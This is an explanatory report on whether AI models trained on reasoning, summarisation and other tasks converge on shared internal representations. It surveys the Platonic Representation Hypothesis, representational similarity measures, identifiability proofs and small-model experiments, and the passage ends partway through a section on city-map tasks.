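# Does training AI models for reasoning, summarisation and question answering give them shared concepts?

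## The claim and what would count as shared concepts

A semantic space is the space of vectors (lists of numbers) in which an AI model places words, sentences or images, so that position reflects meaning. Current AI models are neural networks, programs that pass each input through a stack of layers, each with many artificial neurons. The activation levels of a layer's neurons, listed in order, are the model's representation of the input at that layer. If a layer had two neurons, each representation would be a point on a sheet of paper. Real layers have thousands, so nobody can draw the space, but distance and direction work much as they do on paper. In an example from Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), a language model's vector for "dog" is fairly close to the vectors for "pet", "bark" and "furry" and farther from those for "Platonic"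 and "molasses".

These positions depend on the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one neuron affects another. The weights start out random and change through training, so no programmer chooses the positions. In each training step, the network produces an output for an example, a formula measures the error, and an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Each shift also moves the points. Over many steps, points for inputs that call for the same output tend to move closer together and away from the rest, so that after training the classes form clusters, as *Understanding AI* (2024) describes.

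Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, measured this in very small networks, which they trained to sort light-spectrum readings of colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. In networks with three to ten neurons in the middle ("hidden") layer, the distances between samples in that layer correlated at only about 0.23 with the distances between the raw readings, so the trained layout was not a copy of the input. In a companion experiment, greens that were scattered among other colours in the readings were grouped together in the hidden layer.

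Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage they call pretraining. They then train it further, or test it, on downstream tasks such as reasoning problems, summarisation and question answering. People treat these as tests of general intelligence because none of them is limited to one subject. A question may be about tax law or tides. Summarising a text requires judging which parts matter, and solving a reasoning problem requires combining facts in an order that no earlier example spelled out. On this view, a rule that depends on the wording of particular sentences would soon fail at these tasks, so anything that succeeds must have concepts, which are more general in that they cover many different instances and carry over to new ones.

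### Three inferences

From there it is a short step to the view that training on such tasks gives models shared concepts. That view runs together three inferences:

(a) Success on such tasks requires general concepts.

(b) Models trained on such tasks arrive at the same concepts.

(c) Similar outputs from different models show a common conceptualisation of the world.

Each can fail while the others hold. Models might all have general concepts but divide the world into different categories. They might also agree on nearly every answer while each relies on its own set of shortcuts.

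According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill drew a version of inference (a) in 2022. They took the linguistic abilities of large models as a sign that the models' internal spaces have roughly the geometry of human conceptual spaces, and cited evidence that distances in networks match human judgements of similarity. That evidence includes shallow word-embedding models, which do little more than assign each word a vector. These models also correlate significantly with human ratings, though they can neither summarise a text nor solve a problem. So a human-like layout does not require general ability, and finding one in an able model does not show that the ability depends on it. On Piantadosi and Hill's theory of meaning, a concept must also have inferential relations to other concepts and combine with them into thoughts. *A Philosophical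 Introduction to Language Models* calls it debatable whether similarity structure can provide this.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known form of inference (b). It proposes that neural networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces", even when their training goals, datasets and modalities (kinds of data, such as text and images) differ. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only shadows on a wall. Texts and pictures correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that models increasingly recover the world that produces them.

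Huh and colleagues combine two claims. The first is that all well-performing networks represent the world in the same way, which Bansal and colleagues had already described in 2021 as an "Anna Karenina scenario". The second is that this common representation reflects the statistics of the underlying reality, meaning which events occur and which occur together. Huh and colleagues' main score for agreement between language and vision models is higher for more capable language models but reaches only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference.

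They also limit the hypothesis to systems optimised for many tasks. A program that predicts protein structure and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, since each may rely on shortcuts that work without representing reality. So (b) depends on (a) more than it first appears to, because if a bundle of shortcuts can also pass a broad set of tests, much of the pressure towards one representation disappears. Two models also cannot converge fully if their inputs carry different information, and it is hard to see how a photograph would convey a belief in the freedom of speech.

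Several critics accept that models converge but reject the Platonic reading of this convergence. *Reality and Practice*, a 2026 conference paper, points out that the mathematics of the hypothesis only compares relations among data points, so the idea of an ideal reality behind them is an addition to the mathematics. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that a statistical model of reality is not a representation, so representations could not converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) allows a modest reading, in which models come to share a statistical model of whatever generates their data, and suggests that any stronger reading may need an analysis of what representations do in tasks. The modest reading is enough for the question of shared concepts, because two models could share a concept even if it fits the world badly.

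Inference (c), from similar answers to similar internal layouts, cannot hold strictly, because networks that give identical answers can have different layouts. Suppose one neuron's activations become ten times larger and the weights applied to them ten times smaller. Every answer stays the same, but the distances in that layer change because differences along that neuron's axis now count ten times as much. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) describes the general case, in which transforming one layer's activations by any invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by the inverse leaves the output unchanged. But training does not pick at random among networks that give the same answers. The paper notes that the usual training procedure is itself sensitive to such rescaling, so whether similar answers tend to come with similar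 layouts remains an empirical question.

### Five strengths of sharing

The blog post *Representational Convergence is not One Thing* suggests that most disagreements between papers on whether models share concepts are about which level of sameness counts, not about empirical facts. That seems right for much of the dispute, but not all of it. This report distinguishes five strengths of sharing.

1. Same answers. The models give the same outputs to the same inputs. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) treats this functional similarity separately from representational similarity, which concerns the vectors inside.
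2. Same decodable information. Researchers can recover the same facts from both models' representations with a probe, a simple classifier that they train on the vectors. A probe might recover from each model whether a sentence is about an animal.
3. Same neighbours. The items closest to any given item are the same in both models.
4. Same distances. The whole pattern of near and far matches, including how far apart the distant items are.
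5. Same use in computation. The later layers of both models do the same thing with the concept, so that a corresponding change to the representation has the same effect on what follows.

*The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations* (Lin and Kriegeskorte, 2024) draws a distinction for brains similar to the one between neighbours and distances. Geometry is the full table of distances, and topology is a further abstraction from it.

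Some of these five imply others, but they do not form a single order in which each implies all those below it. Identical distances guarantee identical neighbours. They also guarantee that whatever a linear probe can read from one space, another linear probe can read from the other, because the two spaces differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a shift. They do not guarantee identical answers or use, since the later layers may treat the same layout differently.

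Each strength of the claim also leaves a choice about how much difference between representations to allow. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the Platonic hypothesis as convergence to the same representation "up to some transform". The more transforms one allows, the weaker the claim, and it can become empty. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a similarity score unaffected by any invertible linear transform gives the same result for all representations with at least as many independent dimensions as there are test items. With a thousand sentences and several thousand neurons, such a score could not distinguish a good match from a bad one.

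### Comparing spaces that have no axes in common

The twelfth neuron of one network has no counterpart in another, and the second network may not have the same number of neurons. Philosophers were debating what follows from this long before large language models existed. Paul Churchland had proposed that a network's concepts are positions in its activation space, with nearby positions similar in meaning. In 1992 Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore asked when two such spaces count as the same. They answered that the spaces must at least have the same dimensions, with the same meanings. But whether two dimensions have the same meaning is the kind of question the theory was supposed to settle.

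In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) imagine two people who have the same concept of Nebraska, except that one thinks it is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's semantic space has a dimension that the second's lacks, and Fodor and Lepore call similarity across spaces with different dimensions "undefined". In their picture, each dimension is assumed to stand for something, such as blueness or height. *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* (2024) observes that it is difficult to say much about what the dimensions stand for in large language models, which makes matching them up even less promising.

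Churchland replied in 1998 by no longer defining content in terms of the axes of the space. *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (Shea, 2003) quotes a version in which a point gets its content from its position relative to all the other contentful points in the space and from its causal relations to stable features of the environment. Relative position stays the same when the number of neurons changes, and Churchland could cite a test that measured it.

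For their test, Laakso and Cottrell presented the same colour samples to two networks, computed the distance between every pair of samples within each network, and correlated the two lists of distances. For m samples, each list has m(m − 1)/2 entries, however many neurons the networks have. Networks with three to ten hidden neurons correlated with one another at about 0.93 on average. In another experiment, the networks received the readings in different numerical codes, as if they had different sense organs, and for three of the four codes the correlations across codes were all above 0.8. A fuller study in 2000, as Shea describes it, compared the rank order of the distances, from the closest pair to the most distant, and again found high agreement among networks with at least three hidden neurons.

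This answers the charge that the comparison is undefined, but it is much weaker evidence that networks find the same concepts by themselves, because every network learned the same five colour labels from its trainers. Samples with the same label end up close together and samples with different labels end up apart, which alone produces a good part of any high correlation. Laakso and Cottrell also found a correlation of only about 0.3 when they compared networks across the two codes of their second 1998 experiment. They attributed this to shorter training. Shea mentions work by Dawson and colleagues from 2000 in which networks trained on a single task reached quite different layouts, although that work did not use the same measure.

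### Three measures on four concepts

Neuroscientists now use the name representational similarity analysis (RSA) for correlating two tables of distances between the same items. It compares the distances within one model to the distances within the other, without directly comparing vectors across models.

Nearest-neighbour overlap, or mutual kNN, compares only each item's closest neighbours. For each item, researchers list the k closest items in each model and count how many appear on both lists. The score is the average count divided by k, so it runs from 0 to 1. Huh and colleagues rely mainly on this measure, and so does *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), which extends the hypothesis to models that predict the effects of actions.

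Kornblith and colleagues introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA) as a way to compare networks. It starts from similarities instead of distances. Let K be the table of inner products between all n items in one model (multiply matching coordinates and add up), and L the same table for the other model. Then

CKA(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / √( tr(KHKH) · tr(LHLH) ), where H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ.

The matrix H centres each table by removing its row and column averages. The numerator multiplies the two centred tables entry by entry and sums the products, and the denominator scales the result so that identical tables score 1. CKA stays the same if a space is rotated or enlarged equally in all directions, but changes if the space is stretched in a single direction. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives the formula for a hybrid, CKNNA, which keeps only pairs of items that are near neighbours in both models.

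An example with one dimension and four concepts shows how much the measures can differ. Model A puts dog at 0, wolf at 1, cat at 3 and jellyfish at 7. Model B is the same except that jellyfish is at 20. Every concept has the same nearest neighbour in both models. Dog and wolf are nearest to each other, cat is nearest to wolf, and jellyfish is nearest to cat. The six distances between pairs are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7 in model A and, for the same pairs, 1, 2, 3, 17, 19 and 20 in model B. The two sets of distances correlate at about 0.92. Their rank order is identical, so a test in the style of Laakso and Cottrell's 2000 study would show a perfect match. But a rule that groups concepts within five units of each other would put jellyfish with cat in model A and leave it ungrouped in model B.

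Now let model C have A's positions with wolf and cat swapped, and let model D be A's mirror image.

| Compared with model A (0, 1, 3, 7) | Nearest-neighbour overlap (k = 1) | RSA, distances | RSA, rank order | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model B (0, 1, 3, 20) | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Model C (0, 3, 1, 7) | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Model D (0, −1, −3, −7) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

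Models A and C share no nearest neighbours, and in model C a dog is closer to a cat than to a wolf. Their RSA and CKA scores are still 0.70 or more, mostly because both models place the jellyfish far from everything else. A few large distances can dominate either score. Neighbour overlap has the opposite weakness and does not detect the displaced jellyfish in model B at all.

These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. With four concepts, for example, pairing the items of two models at random gives an expected nearest-neighbour overlap of one third. Calibration corrects a score by comparing it with scores from random pairings. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) applies such a correction to the evidence for convergence.

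### From layout to use

Fodor and Lepore did not accept that Laakso and Cottrell had answered them. They replied that the axes in the colour experiment are neurons, so the test compares states of networks, and showing that similar states have similar contents requires a further argument. They imagine two people who agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but one of them also believes that rocks are rather animate and about as abstract as the natural numbers. Their concepts of rocks match on the three shared dimensions, but few people would say they have the same concept.

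This objection also applies to measurements on AI models. A similarity score covers only the items the researcher chose, and two models that agree on those may differ on others. Christopher Wolfram, who studies representational similarity in language models, told Quanta Magazine that a result on one dataset does not show how it generalises.

The relative positions of points do not determine what the points represent. The positions 0, 1, 3 and 7 could just as well belong to four prices. Only the researcher's pairing of inputs establishes that a point in one model and a point in another both stand for dogs. Churchland's formula covers this by including causal relations to the environment, which the similarity scores do not measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly concludes that comparison across different architectures is possible, but that a traditional theory of meaning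 built on similarity faces severe obstacles, because it must explain what words denote and when sentences are true.

The same entry also reports an objection by Francisco Calvo Garzón. Two people who know very different things about their grandmothers should have quite different layouts around that concept in their brains, yet both have the concept of a grandmother. If that is right, matching distances are neither necessary nor sufficient for sharing a concept.

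Use in computation needs separate tests, and the best established is model stitching. Researchers take the early layers of one network and the late layers of another, and train a simple connecting layer (an affine map, which can rotate, stretch and shift the space) to join them. If the combined network performs well, the two representations are compatible once the map is applied. Model D shows why the map is necessary. Suppose the later layers of model A answer "yes" for any concept above 2, which picks out cat and jellyfish. They would answer "no" to everything if given model D's positions, despite perfect scores on all the measures. A connecting layer that multiplies by −1 fixes this. Stitching shows that the second network's late layers can use what the first network's early layers produce, but the first network's own late layers may do something else with it.

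A high similarity score can mislead readers about what information two networks use, even when it is calculated correctly. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that contradictory findings from RSA, especially in comparisons between primate vision and neural networks, could arise from incorrect inferences about mechanism. For example, if every animal in a set of test photographs stands on grass and every vehicle on asphalt, a network that sorts by shape and one that sorts by background will produce much the same table of distances. A photograph of a cow on a motorway would distinguish them, because the first network would group it with the animals and the second with the vehicles.

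## Mathematical arguments for and against convergence

Huh and colleagues give three reasons why separately trained networks should end up with similar representations. The first, which they call the multitask scaling hypothesis, is that every task a network must perform rules out some representations, so fewer will be good enough for a hundred tasks than for ten. They count predicting the next word of a text as many tasks at once. The hypothesis is a version of the idea that harder goals have fewer solutions, which Cao and Yamins (2021) call the contravariance principle in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*.

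The second reason is capacity. If one representation is best for the training goal, two small networks may both be unable to express it and learn different approximations instead. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express it. The third reason is simplicity. A large network could fit its training data in many complicated ways, but developers often encourage simpler fits by penalising large weights, and networks tend towards simple fits even without a penalty. Huh and colleagues suppose that this tendency grows with size and leads large networks towards the same solution.

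The capacity argument depends on there being a single best representation. If many are equally good, a larger network can reach more of them, so size alone makes agreement less likely. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that capacity can fully explain convergence, because a representation depends on the data given to the trained model as well as on the model. The case for convergence therefore depends mainly on the argument from tasks.

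### What a task can fix

Model A of the previous section places dog at 0, wolf at 1, cat at 3 and jellyfish at 7 on a line. Suppose that its later layers answer questions by comparing positions, and that every question is about order, such as which animal is furthest to the right or whether the cat is between the wolf and the jellyfish. Model E places the same animals at 0, 4, 6 and 7, which are model A's gaps in reverse. Both models give the same answer to every question, but the wolf's nearest neighbour is the dog in model A and the cat in model E. Their nearest-neighbour overlap (k = 1) is 0.5, and their distances correlate at only 0.33.

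Adding more order tasks or more concepts does not determine how values are spaced along the line. If h is any strictly increasing function, then h(x) < h(y) exactly when x < y, so a model can stretch or squeeze the line without changing any answer.

Questions about ratios of distances restrict the positions much more. Suppose the dog is at b and the wolf is at b + a. If the cat must be three times as far from the dog as the wolf is, it is at b + 3a or b − 3a. A second question, whether the cat is twice as far from the wolf as the dog is, rules out b − 3a, which is four times as far. Two similar questions put the jellyfish at b + 7a. Every model that passes is then a shifted, enlarged or mirrored copy of model A and scores 1.00 against it on all the measures of the previous section. Ratio questions cannot fix a or b, but this hardly matters for shared concepts.

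The example qualifies the multitask argument in two ways. First, a new task shrinks the set of solutions only if it rules out some representation that passed all the old tasks. Second, the remaining solutions may be few but not similar. After the first ratio question, only two places were left for the cat, and they were on opposite sides of the dog. So the kind of task matters more than the number of tasks. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) reaches a similar view from its own theorem, in which the key factor is whether the tasks together span the space underlying the data. The next section examines the effect of different tasks in small models trained on a map of cities.

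The example also assumes that the later layers can only compare positions. If they could apply a lookup table instead, a model with the animals in scrambled order would also pass the order tasks, as long as no two animals shared a position. The constraints a task places on a network's representations therefore depend on how the later layers use those representations.

A bias towards simplicity might determine what the tasks leave open. If training always favoured equal spacing, every network trained on order questions would put the animals at 0, 1, 2 and 3. Their layouts would match exactly because of the shared training method, although nothing about the animals called for that spacing. Huh and colleagues connect simplicity to reality by further assuming that the fundamental laws of nature are simple.

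### An idealised world

Huh and colleagues also prove convergence for one kind of learner in an idealised world. This world is a sequence of discrete events. A camera or a writer turns each event into an observation, always the same one for the same event and never the same one for two different events. The learner is contrastive, which means that it trains to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. If the world is smooth enough, its best possible representation f satisfies

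f(a)·f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)) ] + c,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur within the same stretch of time and c is a constant. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of a and b. It is about 2.1 if they occur together eight times as often as chance would predict, and 0 if they occur together exactly as often as chance.

Because observations match events one to one, these probabilities are the same whether the observations are pictures or sentences. A picture model and a text model then have the same inner products up to an additive constant. The constant cancels in the distance formula, |f(a) − f(b)|² = f(a)·f(a) + f(b)·f(b) − 2f(a)·f(b), so every distance would be the same in both models.

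As a check on real data, Huh and colleagues built one layout of colours from how often colours occur together in images and others from language models. All roughly resembled the layout of human colour perception. Colour suits the proof unusually well because colour words and colour patches match almost one to one. Most text doesn't match images this closely; "a dog in a park", for example, describes countless photographs. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not strictly hold for observations that lose information or involve chance.

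### Exactly equal outputs

A different line of proof makes no assumption about how the world produces data. It starts from the outputs. Language models are closer to the ratio questions than to the order questions, because they must give a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a probability is a graded answer. At the last step, a language model computes

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)).

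Here x is the text so far, f(x) is its representation in the last layer, and g(y) is an output vector the model stores for token y. The sum runs over all tokens y′. Many image classifiers have the same form, with labels in place of tokens.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) restates a theorem about such models from several earlier papers, including one by Roeder and colleagues (2021). Suppose two models have last layers with the same number of dimensions, M, and give exactly the same probability to every output for every input. Suppose also that one of them meets a diversity condition. This requires M + 1 tokens y₀, …, y_M for which the M differences g(yᵢ) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, and M + 1 inputs x₀, …, x_M for which the M differences f(xᵢ) − f(x₀) are also linearly independent. Then f(x) = A f′(x)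 for every input x, where f′ gives the other model's representations and A is a fixed invertible matrix.

The proof is short. Subtracting the log-probability of y₀ from that of y removes the sum in the denominator:

log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

In two dimensions, three tokens give two such equations, enough to solve for the two coordinates of f(x). The second model has the same log-probabilities, so its equations have the same left-hand sides. We can therefore set the right-hand sides equal and solve for f(x) as a linear function of f′(x). The coefficients depend only on the output vectors, so they are the same for every input.

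A linear probe that works on one model can then be converted into one that works just as well on the other. Neighbours may still differ between the models, because A can stretch the space along one axis, as rescaling a neuron did in the previous section.

The diversity condition is easy for language models to meet because they have many more tokens in their vocabularies than dimensions in their representations. GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, has about 50,000 tokens and on the order of a thousand dimensions. Two models from different developers often differ in both vocabulary and number of dimensions, in which case the theorem as stated doesn't apply to them. The hardest assumption to meet is that both models give exactly the same probabilities. Separately trained models never do this for every text, so the theorem is useful in practice only if a similar result holds when the probabilities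 are nearly equal.

### Nearly equal outputs

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how closely two probability distributions agree. It is the average of log(p/p′) over outputs drawn from p, and it is zero when the distributions are identical. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two models' output distributions can be arbitrarily close to zero while their representations remain far from being linear transformations of each other.

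An example with four labels in a plane shows how. All output vectors have length ρ. In the first model, the output vector for dog points east, wolf north, cat west and jellyfish south. In the second, cat and jellyfish are swapped. In both models, the representation of each picture has length 1 and points the same way as the output vector of its correct label. No linear map turns the first layout into the second. Such a map would have to leave the east and north vectors unchanged, so by linearity it would also leave the west and south vectors unchanged, but the vectors for cat have to move from west to south.

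Given a picture of a cat, both models assign "cat" the same probability, e^ρ / (e^ρ + 2 + e^−ρ), which is 0.91 for ρ = 3 and 0.995 for ρ = 6. The models differ only in how they divide the remaining probability. The first assigns the least to "dog", whose vector points away from the cats, and the second assigns the least to "wolf". If the output vectors get longer while the representations of the pictures stay the same, the remainder shrinks faster than the disagreement about it grows. The KL divergence between the models, ρ(1 − e^−ρ) / (e^ρ + 2 + e^−ρ), therefore falls from 0.13 at ρ = 3 to 0.015 at ρ = 6 and 0.00007 at ρ = 12.

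The general proof covers two or more dimensions, provided there are more labels than dimensions. Nielsen and colleagues also simulated the construction in two dimensions. They spaced the output vectors evenly around a circle, scattered representations near the vector of the correct label, and made a second model by shuffling the vectors together with their clusters of representations. Then they lengthened the output vectors of both models. They report two measures. The mean canonical correlation is 1 when an invertible linear map turns one set of representations into the other, and close to 0 when the two sets are linearly unrelated. The second measure is their own dissimilarity score, which runs from 0 to 1.

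| Length of output vectors (ρ) | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation | Dissimilarity of representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 | 0.9996 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 | 0.9998 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 | 0.9995 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 | 0.9998 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.9999 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 0.9998 |

As a corollary, if each input in a dataset has only one correct label, two models can both reach training error arbitrarily close to zero and still have representations that are far from linearly equivalent.

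To test whether training produces such pairs, Nielsen and colleagues trained ten image classifiers, identical except for their random starting weights, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They limited the last layer to two dimensions to make the layout of the classes visible. In all ten networks, cats were next to dogs and trucks were next to cars, but the positions of other classes varied. Trucks were between cars and ships in one network and between cars and horses in another. These two networks had almost the same test error (1.18 and 1.19), but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55.

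This resembles the construction but is not an instance of the theorem, because the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, which is not small. Two dimensions are also a severe restriction, because each class on a circle has only two neighbours, while in a thousand dimensions a class can be close to everything it resembles. Cats and dogs did stay next to each other. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that pictures of the two are so alike that separating them would reduce accuracy, whereas several placements of the other classes work equally well.

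The difference in layout barely affects the KL divergence because the divergence weights each disagreement by the probability of the output. In the example with four labels, the two models' log-probabilities of "dog" for a picture of a cat differ by ρ, so at ρ = 12 one model's probability is about 160,000 times the other's. Both probabilities are so small that this disagreement adds almost nothing to the divergence. But the identifiability proof uses these log-probabilities to recover the layout.

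Nielsen and colleagues therefore define a distance that gives unlikely outputs their full weight. For each label y, let ψ(y) be the standard deviation, over inputs, of log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x). The central quantity is the standard deviation over inputs of

log p(y|x)/ψ(y) − log p′(y|x)/ψ′(y).

The distance takes the largest such value over labels, does the same with the roles of inputs and labels exchanged, and adds two terms with small weights to make it a metric. Dividing by ψ removes the effect of lengthening the output vectors, and in the simulation the distance stays at about 1.32 from ρ = 3 to ρ = 18. If the distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε.

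This shows that close outputs imply close representations, but only when the outputs are very close. Since the dissimilarity never exceeds 1, the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.0005 for a thousand. The two CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart. In a smaller experiment on artificial data, wider networks had both closer outputs by this measure and more similar representations, which gives some support to the capacity argument.

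Language models only partly meet the corollary's assumptions. Many words can follow "The animal in the garden was a", and a good model has to give each of them roughly the right probability. Lengthening the output vectors until one word takes all the probability would make the model's predictions on new text worse. But nearly all of a vocabulary is implausible after any given text, and the KL divergence depends little on how a model ranks the implausible words. Each word is plausible somewhere, so agreement over enough varied text might still determine the whole layout, though none of these theorems guarantees it.

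### Layers before the last

Everything since the idealised world concerns the last layer, whose vectors feed directly into the output formula. Earlier layers can vary more without changing the output, as Braun and colleagues showed in a 2025 conference paper on deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply by matrices. Suppose a network with two hidden neurons receives an animal's weight and fur length and should output its weight. One such network stores weight in its first hidden neuron and leaves the second at zero. Another stores weight in the first and a hundred times the fur length in the second, which its output layer ignores. Both give the same output for every animal, but distances between animals in the second network's hidden layer depend almost entirely on fur length. A third network could have the same hidden layer as the second and output fur length instead, so networks with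 identical representations can still compute different functions.

Training that penalised large weights would probably not leave such a large useless weight in place. The case for convergence depends on simplicity here, because the outputs alone do not rule out the second network.

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turn the contravariance principle into theorems under which earlier layers do have to agree. They consider networks with a non-linear step between layers, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and so puts a bend in a neuron's output at zero. A linear map with a shift can neither make nor remove a bend. So if such maps connect two networks both before and after the non-linear step, the bends must occur at the same inputs in both. Each bend comes from a particular neuron, so the neurons must match one to one, apart from scale. This covers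 only neurons that the task uses, meaning that some inputs fall on each side of their bend and the next layer uses their output. They define a task's difficulty for a layer as the smallest number of such neurons that can solve it.

A second theorem shows that if a linear map connects two networks at the final layer, and no layer contains redundant neurons, the match extends back through each earlier layer. The exceptions have measure zero among all possible settings of the weights. In transformers, the type of network behind current language models, the theorems are weaker for the residual stream. This is the running vector to which each layer adds its result, and there the networks match up to a linear map but not neuron by neuron.

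It is uncertain whether language models satisfy these conditions. Yamins and Nayebi list the absence of redundancy as something to test. They argue that it is not far-fetched, since enlarging models together with their training data keeps reducing prediction error, which suggests that the added neurons are useful. They also see no reason why training should favour the exceptional weights, but they have not proved that it does not. The backward argument also starts from a linear match at the final layer, and Nielsen and colleagues showed that nearly equal probabilities do not guarantee one. The theorems are about networks that solve the same task, whereas the Platonic hypothesis is about networks trained on different tasks, for which Yamins and Nayebi expect much lower agreement.

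Two networks can get a low similarity score even if every neuron in each has an exact match in the other. If one network has ten copies of a neuron that represents an object's weight and the other has one, differences in weight count ten times as much in the first network's squared distances. Yamins and Nayebi show that such redundancy can make RSA scores between functionally equivalent networks arbitrarily poor, and they report that linear CKA is similarly sensitive. A low score is therefore weak evidence against shared structure unless researchers correct for redundancy.

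### Different data with a shared structure

Outside the idealised world of one-to-one observations, none of these theorems explains why models trained on different data should agree. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, address this with artificial languages whose structure they control. A grammar generates each sentence as a tree. A symbol at the top expands into two symbols, each of these expands into two more, and after four rounds there are sixteen tokens. Each level has 16 possible symbols, with four rules for expanding each one. Two languages share the rules for the upper levels, which stand for meaning, but have different rules and symbols at the lower levels, which stand for vocabulary and local syntax. To produce a translated pair of sentences, Doshi and colleagues generate the upper part of a tree once and complete it in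 each language.

Belief propagation is the best possible algorithm for predicting the next token in such a language. It first works upwards from the tokens seen so far, computing how probable each hidden symbol is at each level. It then works back down to the position of the next token. With four levels, this takes seven steps. Doshi and colleagues assume that a network carries out one step per layer and stores the results in a linear form. From these assumptions, they calculate how similar the two languages should look at each depth.

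Similarity should peak in the middle layers. The first layers process language-specific tokens and rules, the middle layers encode estimates of the shared upper symbols, and the last layers use language-specific rules again to choose a token. The peak should stay below perfect agreement because the middle layers must also carry the lower-level information that the last layers need. Eight-layer transformers trained on these languages showed this profile, both in nearest-neighbour overlap and in a related measure based on how the nearest neighbours in one representation rank in the other. The peak was higher when the languages shared more levels.

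The same profile appeared when Doshi and colleagues trained one transformer on language A and a separately initialised one on language B, so shared weights cannot explain it. To predict well, both networks have to infer the upper part of the tree, where the rules are the same in both languages. Two sentences with similar upper trees therefore end up near each other in the first network, and their translations do the same in the second. With little training data, the networks learned only the lower, language-specific rules and showed little similarity across languages. The similarity grew once they had enough data to learn the shared levels.

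So in this setting, convergence follows from prediction plus a common hidden structure. Doshi and colleagues assumed that structure by building it into the data. How much structure natural languages share, or photographs and captions share, is an empirical question. Where similarity peaks in the network also depends on details of the data. When every tree had the same shape and no sentence mixed the two languages, the transformers tended to find a shortcut that skips the downward steps, and similarity was highest just before the output. In grammars where the shape varies, as it does in natural language, similarity again peaked in the middle.

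The theory predicts that if middle layers mix new, abstract information with older, language-specific information, then subtracting from a layer whatever a linear map can predict from the previous one will make translations look more alike. Doshi and colleagues found this in most layers of the pretrained language models Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, using English sentences paired with Romanian or Polish translations from the European Parliament. In these tests a single model processed both languages, so the result for separately trained models still rests on the artificial models.

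Two languages can have similar neighbourhoods in a model without using the same coordinates. Doshi and colleagues call shared coordinates alignment, and test for it by training a linear probe to read a shared upper symbol from sentences in language A, then applying the probe unchanged to language B. A transformer trained without mixed-language sentences failed this test however much data it had, although its neighbourhoods were similar in the two languages. The probe began to transfer when they replaced some phrases in the training sentences with translations. The amount of data needed was inversely proportional to the share of phrases replaced, so halving that share required about twice as much data. Two models trained separately have no mixed sentences to link their coordinates, so even if their neighbourhoods match, a probe trained on one will not work on the other without a map between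 them of the kind used in stitching.

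## Experiments on small models with a known world

Nobody can list everything a large language model's training text describes, and retraining the model for each combination of tasks would cost too much. With small models, researchers can invent a simple world, generate training data from it, and know in advance what a correct internal representation would contain. They can then add or remove one task at a time and measure how the representations change. Doshi and colleagues used artificial grammars in this way to study shared structure in the data. Other researchers have kept the world fixed and varied the tasks, which tests the multitask argument directly.

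### Seven tasks on one map

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, built a world from 5,075 real cities, each with two coordinates on a flat map. The coordinates never appear in the training data. Each city has a random ID, and a small six-layer transformer learns from lines such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769", which gives the distance between two cities. There are seven such tasks, each involving a different geometric question. Park first trained separate networks on one task each and looked at how the cities were laid out in the fifth layer, along the directions in which they spread most.

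| Task | Question | Layout after training on this task alone |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart are two cities? | Threads |
| Triangle area | What area do three cities enclose? | Arcs |
| Angle | What angle do three cities form? | A sheet |
| Compass | In which of eight directions does one city lie from another? | Separate clusters |
| Inside | Does a city lie within the outline of several others? | A diffuse cloud |
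| Perimeter | How long is the boundary around several cities? | A sheet |
| Crossing | Do the lines joining two pairs of cities cross? | None (the network failed to learn the task) |

A linear probe could recover the coordinates from all six networks that learned their task. But the distances between representations differed across networks trained on different tasks, with CKA as low as 0.48. The distance task produced the layout least like the others.

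That is surprising, because a table of all distances determines the shape of a map, but a table of triangle areas does not, since slanting the whole map sideways leaves every area unchanged. However, a task only requires the map to be somewhere in the space and does not limit what the network stores in the remaining directions, just as the task of reporting an animal's weight did not stop a hidden neuron from storing its fur length.

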